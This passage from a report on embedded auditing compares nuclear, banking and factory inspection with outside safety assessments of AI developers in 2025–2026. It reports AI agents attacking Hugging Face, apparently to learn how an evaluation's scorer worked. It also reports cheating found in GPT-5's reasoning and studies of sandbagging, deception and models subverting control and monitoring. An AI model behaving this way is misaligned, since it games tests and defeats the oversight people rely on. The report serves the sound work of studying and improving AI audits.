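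Resident inspectors are generalists, and specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit periodically to examine subjects such as radiation controls in depth. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025) sets a baseline of about 33 inspection procedures a year for each plant. The NRC adds inspections when the results suggest that a plant's performance is declining.

This balance between residents and specialists is changing. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for a smaller inspection programme that keeps two residents at each plant. Together with changes made in 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, it would cut baseline inspection hours by 38% (NRC, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). Under the NRC's revised plan, residents will take over some subjects from the specialists, and a 175-hour team inspection of a plant's engineering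 will take place every three years instead of every year.

The NRC justifies the cuts by pointing to better plant performance since 2000. Before the vote, Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that experts feared for the agency's independence. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, cited the Fukushima disaster in Japan, which followed years of "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems.

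### Davis-Besse: the inspector saw the rust

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found by chance that corrosion had made a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The hole went through more than six inches of steel and stopped at a thin stainless-steel liner that was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure (*Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*). Boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked through the nozzle and caused the corrosion.

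The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant while this was happening. A report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, includes a picture, shown to one of them during a shutdown in 2000, of rust and boric acid on the lid. The GAO found that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but didn't recognise their importance or fully pass the information on. The NRC also considered the plant's owner a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

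In 1993 the nuclear industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that severe corrosion of a reactor lid was unlikely because someone would notice the leak first (*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*). This assumption may have made the signs easier to dismiss, since an inspector who believed it could take rust on the lid for mainly a cleaning problem.

The NRC set up a task force to review its own performance. In the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the task force concluded that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up properly on relevant experience. It also found that the plant hadn't given safety issues enough attention, and that the NRC hadn't incorporated information it already had into its assessment of the plant. According to the NRC, the task force made 51 recommendations, and a panel of senior managers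 endorsed all but two.

The failure was mostly one of recognition and communication, and replacing one generalist with another might not have solved it. None of these conclusions was that the resident inspectors had become too friendly with the plant's staff.

Constant presence speeds up detection only if the inspector recognises what they see. Suppose a resident has a 1% chance each week of recognising a certain flaw. The chance of finding it within a year is:

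1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 41%

The resident would take 100 weeks on average to find the flaw. A specialist team that visits once a year and recognises the flaw 80% of the time would take about nine months on average, if the flaw is equally likely to start at any point in the year. This comparison favours the resident because it treats each week as a fresh chance, when someone who has already decided that the rust is harmless may never reconsider.

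Resident inspectors should do better with problems that any competent inspector would recognise, such as a missing signature or a switched-off monitor. At an AI developer, a generalist on site could notice within days that staff had skipped a required test, but might see a strange result from a sandbagging test every week without realising what it meant.

### Examiners inside banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, based teams of examiners inside them. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out what had gone wrong.

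Beim's 2009 report found that many supervisors were reluctant to press banks to change. Some interviewees blamed this "excessive deference" on a lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence. One supervisor told him that capture, where supervisors come under the influence of the firms they oversee, had set in within three weeks of starting the job (CU Times, 2014). If that is typical, a limit of several years on postings would come far too late to prevent capture. But this is one person's impression, and Beim did not compare these supervisors with examiners who worked away from the banks.

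According to Common Dreams (2014), the report also found that managers at the New York Fed made decisions by consensus and used layers of vetting to weaken findings, while examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. These examiners already reported to an organisation outside the bank they examined, so outside reporting is not enough if managers can weaken a finding before anyone acts on it.

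It is unclear how much changed afterwards. The record of a later Senate hearing describes troubling reports from former employees about the New York Fed's examination teams (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*), but these were allegations rather than findings from an investigation.

Smaller banks offer better evidence on why some examiners are stricter than others. State and federal agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The law fixes the rotation, so neither the bank nor the examiner can choose who does the next examination. If the same bank gets worse ratings whenever federal examiners come, the difference is probably due to the examiners.

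*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state banks with less than $10 billion in assets (American Banker, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*).

Banks whose state examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the federal examiners were picking up real problems and not just being stricter. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap in leniency to differences in the agencies' staff, money and concern for the local economy. They found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

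This is strong evidence that an examiner's employer affects the result, but it is little evidence about familiarity, because the study compared agencies rather than long and short postings and left out the largest banks, where examiners worked on site. For AI audits, it supports alternating between auditors with different employers and incentives. A state agency that worries about losing a big developer's jobs and taxes might be lenient even if it changed its staff every year.

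Alternating between audit firms would also help a regulator detect leniency. If one firm repeatedly passed developers that another failed a year later, the regulator could investigate why. But with only about a dozen frontier developers, the regulator would need several years of audits to tell a lenient firm from an unlucky one.

### Return visits to factories

Many companies that buy from factories abroad send auditors to check working conditions there. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams reported fewer violations in four situations, according to Hugill, Short and Toffel's summary (2021):

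- the team had been to that supplier before
- its members had less experience or training
- all its members were men
- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer

The result on payment agrees with the randomised trial in Gujarat, so it is the most convincing of the four. Nobody assigned these audit teams at random, so inexperienced teams may have gone to easier factories. The result on return visits is especially hard to interpret, because a factory may have fewer violations the second time if it fixed the ones auditors found the first time.

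One way to avoid this problem is to look at what happens after the inspection, because a factory that has really improved should have fewer recalls, whoever inspects it. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) did this for American medical device factories, comparing 4,767 FDA inspections with 2,863 earlier or later product recalls in the same industry over seven years (DOTmed, 2017).

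The risk of a recall was 21% higher when the same investigator inspected a plant for a second time, and 57% higher after the third inspection (Citeline, *BFFs With FDA?*). An investigator's findings predicted recalls very well on a first visit but much less well on later ones, Ball said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). He thinks investigators may become complacent, while Siemsen suggests that a plant may relax its standards once its managers know the investigator (Cutting Tool Engineering, *UI study*).

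The figure for third visits is less certain than the one for second visits, because the data include 1,285 second visits but only 171 third ones (*Online Appendices A and B*). Another possible explanation is that the agency tends to send the same investigator back to plants it is worried about, which would have more recalls even if the investigator stayed just as strict. The researchers estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, but nobody has tested this in practice.

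Suppose the effect is real and carries over to AI audits. In the first section's example, a pass lowers the chance that a release is unsafe from 10% to 3.6%. If familiarity led the same auditor to pass 60% of unsafe releases instead of 30%, a pass would lower that chance only to 6.9%. Readers of the audit report couldn't see the difference, so auditors have a reason to disclose how often they have worked at the company before.

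### Rotation, mixed teams and outside reporting

The device and factory studies moderately support rotation, but neither shows how long a posting should last. The NRC hasn't settled on a length either. In 1997 its staff thought a five-year limit had helped keep resident inspectors objective, but they were already planning to try a seven-year limit (NRC, 1997). In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit from seven years to ten because the posts were hard to fill (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*) explained that residents live near their plants, so the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years.

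The commissioners also asked for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention. An assessment of whether residents find fewer problems in their ninth year than in their second would be more useful to anyone designing audits elsewhere, but the commissioners didn't ask for one.

The NRC's reason for long postings is weaker for AI developers. Several of the largest are based in or near San Francisco, so an assessor could often change companies without moving home. Rotation would also take little working time. A three-month handover, roughly what the NRC allows at fuel plants, is 2.5% of a ten-year posting and about 8% of a three-year one. The larger difficulties are that few people have the right skills and that a developer may not want someone who knows its secrets to start assessing a competitor. A waiting period between companies would help protect secrets but would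 make the shortage of assessors worse.

Short visits to other sites are a milder form of rotation. The NRC requires resident inspectors at fuel plants to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Such rules are easy to neglect when staff are busy or absent. In 2025 the NRC gave itself a red rating, the worst, on a measure of whether reactor residents got varied experience, and it blamed that year's government shutdown (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*).

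The evidence for mixed teams is weaker. Davis-Besse is a good argument for combining residents with visiting specialists, but it is a single case, and specialists might also have assumed that someone would notice a leak first. The factory study links training and mixed-sex teams to more reported violations but does not show that they cause auditors to find more. Even so, pairing an embedded generalist with specialists in security or sandbagging seems sensible, since it costs less than keeping every kind of expert on site all year.

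The evidence for an outside reporting line comes mainly from case histories. Boeing's authorised representatives show the danger of a company employing the people who check it, and the New York Fed shows that an outside employer can also suppress bad news. Embedded assessors could therefore record findings in a log that their managers can comment on but not edit. The board or regulator would then see the original wording even if a manager decided the finding was unimportant.

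We found no study that measures whether resident inspectors detect problems sooner than visiting teams, or how residents' strictness changes over a posting. An AI regulator could collect this evidence cheaply. Each year, an auditor who has never worked at the company could repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the embedded assessor's work before seeing the assessor's conclusions. If these auditors find more missed problems the longer the assessor has been there, the postings are too long.

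## Audits carried out at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Nuclear inspectors can spend years at one plant, but the longest announced stay by an embedded assessor at an AI developer seems to be four months. Until recently, outside evaluators rarely worked inside these companies. They often received the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

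### Reviewing the developer's own work

Two of the main outside reviews of 2025 started from work the developer had already done. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists one of these, METR's review of a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a list of assumptions, which is quicker than searching a company's files, but readers have to trust the answers.

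The other review concerned gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Someone could retrain such a model for harmful purposes, so OpenAI retrained it in this way to see how dangerous it could become in biology and hacking. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the big developers could repeat such large experiments. The company therefore showed outside assessors its methods and results, and collected their recommendations over several weeks. It changed its retraining process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

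That makes the gpt-oss review one of the few cases where outsiders can see what an audit changed. Its weakness is that the assessors worked from OpenAI's own experiments. They could point out a gap in the method but would have struggled to notice a mistake that didn't show in the results.

METR also tested models itself. For GPT-5, it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the evaluation, and the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading (METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025)). It also used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review turned up many cases of cheating. A checklist takes little time and seems to make a test more informative, at least when the company answers honestly.

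Tests that are too short tend to make a model look safer than it is. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 than it had for earlier models, and that METR expected higher scores with more effort to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it and Anthropic had run their own safety tests on each other's models that summer. A rival has the expertise to find faults and a reason to look for them, but these models had already been released.

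In early 2026 METR moved from assessing single models to assessing whole companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, like the yearly reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose, rather than at each model release.

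### Six days on site after the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If all three were there for eight hours every day, they had 144 hours on site between them. The auditors in the sandbagging game had 160 hours to examine five models.

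METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Reading every item at one minute each would take three people almost ten working weeks. The investigators instead gave much of the reading to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

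In Anthropic's test with saboteur models, an automated agent had similar trouble summarising thousands of conversations. Such errors affect some findings more than others. An AI agent may well overlook one revealing message, but it is less likely to be badly wrong about whether hundreds of agents took part. METR's view that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked is more open to doubt, because it depends on how someone interpreted the messages.

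The investigators published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. If they had read everything themselves, the report would probably not have come out until well into the autumn. Publishing sooner was useful because other developers could use the findings to check their own agents. Still, a second team could now check a random sample of the messages to see how often the investigators' AI agents had misread them.

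### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine how the company monitors its agents. According to CNA, a news outlet, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system and related security controls. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

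The period contains 16 working days, so the two researchers spent at most 32 person-days on site. They found weaknesses that OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed, which is probably the best evidence so far that embedding helps auditors find real problems quickly. But nobody knows how many weaknesses they missed, or how many they would have found from outside.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the researchers finished on site and 93 days after the exercise began. The researchers were at OpenAI for less than a quarter of those 93 days. Writing, repairs and negotiations over the summary may all have contributed to the delay, and it is unclear which took longest.

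OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system while the researchers were there. Their findings describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, so the information was at least three months old when it was published.

### Four embedded assessors

OpenAI announced a larger programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its promises under the White House accord. It also reports that California had just sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

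Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). They want to know whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or later models, under control. They will ask:

- whether training rewards subversion
- whether tests can provoke it
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally
- whether a model's reasoning would give it away

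Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and documents from safety cases. They can also query a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce is therefore auditing the tests as much as the models. If a model scores well on a deception test, for example, Transluce can ask whether the test would have detected lying.

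METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let METR set its own priorities within agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have reached only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

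Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. It plans to publish some findings, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, which supports Mowshowitz's view that this looks like contract work. Goodfire may well help OpenAI fix problems, but the arrangement is closer to consulting than to an audit.

The table compares the main engagements. A dash means no reliable information was found. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*).

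| Engagement | Staff and time | Scope and access | Payment | Right to publish | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage risk report, 2025 | – | The report's argument; Anthropic's answers to a list of assumptions | None | – | Some assumptions had strong support, others limited |
| METR and others on gpt-oss, 2025 | Several weeks | OpenAI's methods and results | OpenAI offers payment; METR takes none | With OpenAI's approval | Gaps in the method, which led OpenAI to change it |
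| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | – | The model and its reasoning; answers to a checklist | None | After OpenAI's review | Deliberate underperformance unlikely; many cases of cheating |
| METR and another researcher on the Hugging Face attack, July–August 2026 | 3 people, 6 days on site | Records of the agents' activity | – | – | About 700 agents took part |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July–11 August 2026 | 2 people, 3 weeks | Monitoring of agents; code, documents, some staff | – | A broad summary, with redactions | Several new weaknesses |
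| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 people, 4 months | Subversion; selected models, training records, approved staff | – | Two reports, with redactions | None known yet |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | 6 weeks | Internal alignment tests; a handful of models, transcripts | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Its own report, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models | None known yet |
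| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | – | The largest reinforcement learning run; model versions, monitoring records | None | – | None known yet |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | – | Models' internals during training | – | Some findings | None known yet |

### OpenAI's rules for assessors

Each agreement first sets the scope of the audit. Apollo's access at OpenAI covers agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or a security risk, or if it is protected as intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

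A narrow scope leaves less to negotiate and read at the start, but it can cause delays later if the auditor needs material outside it. Transluce can request more access during the audit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If Transluce finds at the end of its second week that it needs another set of logs, and OpenAI takes two weeks to agree, Transluce will have two weeks left to read them. Apollo could handle the same delay more easily because it has about 17 weeks. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

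OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A list of approved experts may help assessors find the right person faster. But an employee who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to speak up if the company will hear about it first. The private interviews and anonymous surveys that Homewood and colleagues suggest would be better for finding such problems.

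Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can publish what staff say in these conversations only if OpenAI attests to it (formally confirms it) or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a weekend. If OpenAI confirms this, Apollo can report it almost at once. If OpenAI declines, Apollo has to look for proof in the logs, which could take days and might require access it doesn't have. If it finds no proof, it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

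A good argument for the rule is that staff can be mistaken, and a company takes a bigger risk by formally attesting to something false than an engineer does by misremembering a date. However, the rule also lets OpenAI slow down the findings it likes least by declining to confirm them.

Redaction has become easier for readers to see. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. The terms also made assessors' own work confidential if they had produced it with a model that wasn't yet public. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

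Under the November terms, OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they will know when a conclusion rests on trust in the assessor. After the summer pilot, they couldn't tell whether anything important was missing.

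Transluce's agreement has a bigger gap, because Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Suppose it tests five models and finds a serious problem only in the one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The public report would cover only the other four, so the public wouldn't learn about the problem. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness, except that here the auditors would know about the problem. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management should at least see the finding.

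Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a manager skipped an approval, since publishing that wouldn't help anyone attack the company.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, they first try to resolve it through Transluce's contact at the company. Transluce can then escalate the dispute to executives and the committee, and can also go to the committee directly. If each of these three stages took a week, a dispute would use up half of the six-week pilot. The committee is independent of management but is still part of OpenAI, whereas Brundage and colleagues want an outside mediator. Transluce's strongest remedy is probably its right to report a refusal.

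### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Most of the criticism of the November programme is that it falls short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessments were very narrow in scope, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell the assessors what the assessors are missing.

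Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Mother Jones, METR had proposed a more thorough assessment in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed one was less expansive. The magazine, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors examine and sets different terms for each assessor.

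OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, replied that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Developers also worry that assessors could take secrets to a competitor.

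The assessors mostly present the pilots as a start. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a fuller follow-up assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, but he doesn't think the programme meets Altman's pledge.

The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Whether the narrower access is enough depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer. Transluce could judge whether a deception test is well designed without reading anyone's Slack messages, but Apollo can't easily show that no model attempted subversion during internal use if OpenAI selects which models and periods Apollo sees.

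On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the AI safety pilot (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had described wider access, including to monitoring information. If Meinke is right, Apollo could answer part of its question about training and very little of the other three questions. Apollo's reports should give a fuller account, because Apollo kept the right to describe the limits on its work.

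Some critics also fear that assessors will be too close to OpenAI. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI and the assessors describe the work as "collaborations". Inspectors in other industries raise concern when they are posted to one company for a long time. A pilot of a few weeks is too short for that, but some assessors worked with OpenAI before the pilots. METR's list of evaluations includes OpenAI models going back to GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help keep individual assessors independent but would do less for the independence of an organisation that needs OpenAI's permission for its next project.

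### The October dismissals

By 12 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He argued that embedded auditing achieves its aims only if auditors have employee-level access.

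Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show that self-policing is dangerous. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so he probably hears more from employees with complaints than from those without.

OpenAI's public response, as reported by Boise State Public Radio, is that it is providing deep access and plans to expand the work. The report doesn't give the company's reasons for the dismissals, so it doesn't establish whether they were related to Korbak's help for the evaluators.

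The dismissals could affect audits even if audits played no part in them. An employee who suspects that helping an assessor will hurt their career will say less, and OpenAI's approval rules make it hard to talk privately. Assessors could gauge the problem with an anonymous survey asking staff whether they would feel safe reporting a concern to an assessor.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, but OpenAI appeared to be the first to act on the idea, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, an Italian report from November 2026. Anthropic's assessors had therefore probably not started by then, and we found no list of their names or terms.

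A red-teamer has already spent three weeks inside Anthropic for METR's report on several developers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR also lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, dated 22 September 2026, the day the model was released. Neither shows how Anthropic's assessors will work. When Anthropic publishes their terms, the most useful comparisons with OpenAI will be whether assessors can talk to staff without approval and whether they can publish findings about internal models.

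### Who can do this work, and who pays

The same few organisations do much of this work. METR and Apollo Research both assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 (Apollo's assessment is in its *Scheming research*), and both are now among OpenAI's four embedded assessors.

METR's list of evaluations, a rough measure of throughput, includes nine from 2025, six of them done in partnership with developers, and two from January to late September 2026. In 2026 METR also produced the report on several developers, investigated the Hugging Face attack and took part in the summer pilot, so it didn't do less work that year. It had already said in its November 2025 report that it wanted to assess whole companies instead of focusing on single models. Deeper audits seem to be replacing quicker ones, although the list doesn't record how many hours each evaluation took.

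Apollo Research has grown, but it also has priorities other than evaluations. At the end of 2024, it was still looking for long-term donors willing to give at least a million dollars a year, and its leaders spent much of their time raising money (Apollo Research, 2024). By May 2026, it had three people in San Francisco and hoped to have more than ten by the end of the year (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Evaluations had become the second priority of its research on scheming, after studying whether and how scheming will arise in future models, and it was also developing software for monitoring AI agents.

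Each assessor has a different financial conflict of interest. METR and Transluce take no fee from OpenAI for this work, which avoids the incentive that corrupted audits in Gujarat, but both still depend on the company for access, and METR also depends on it for tokens. Apollo's monitoring software could give it a commercial interest in how developers view their own monitoring. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which gives it an unusual reason to stay on good terms with the company.

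Staffing may limit audits more than money does. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, the pilot will take two person-years. Doing the same at a dozen developers every year would take 24 full-time staff and cover only one kind of risk.
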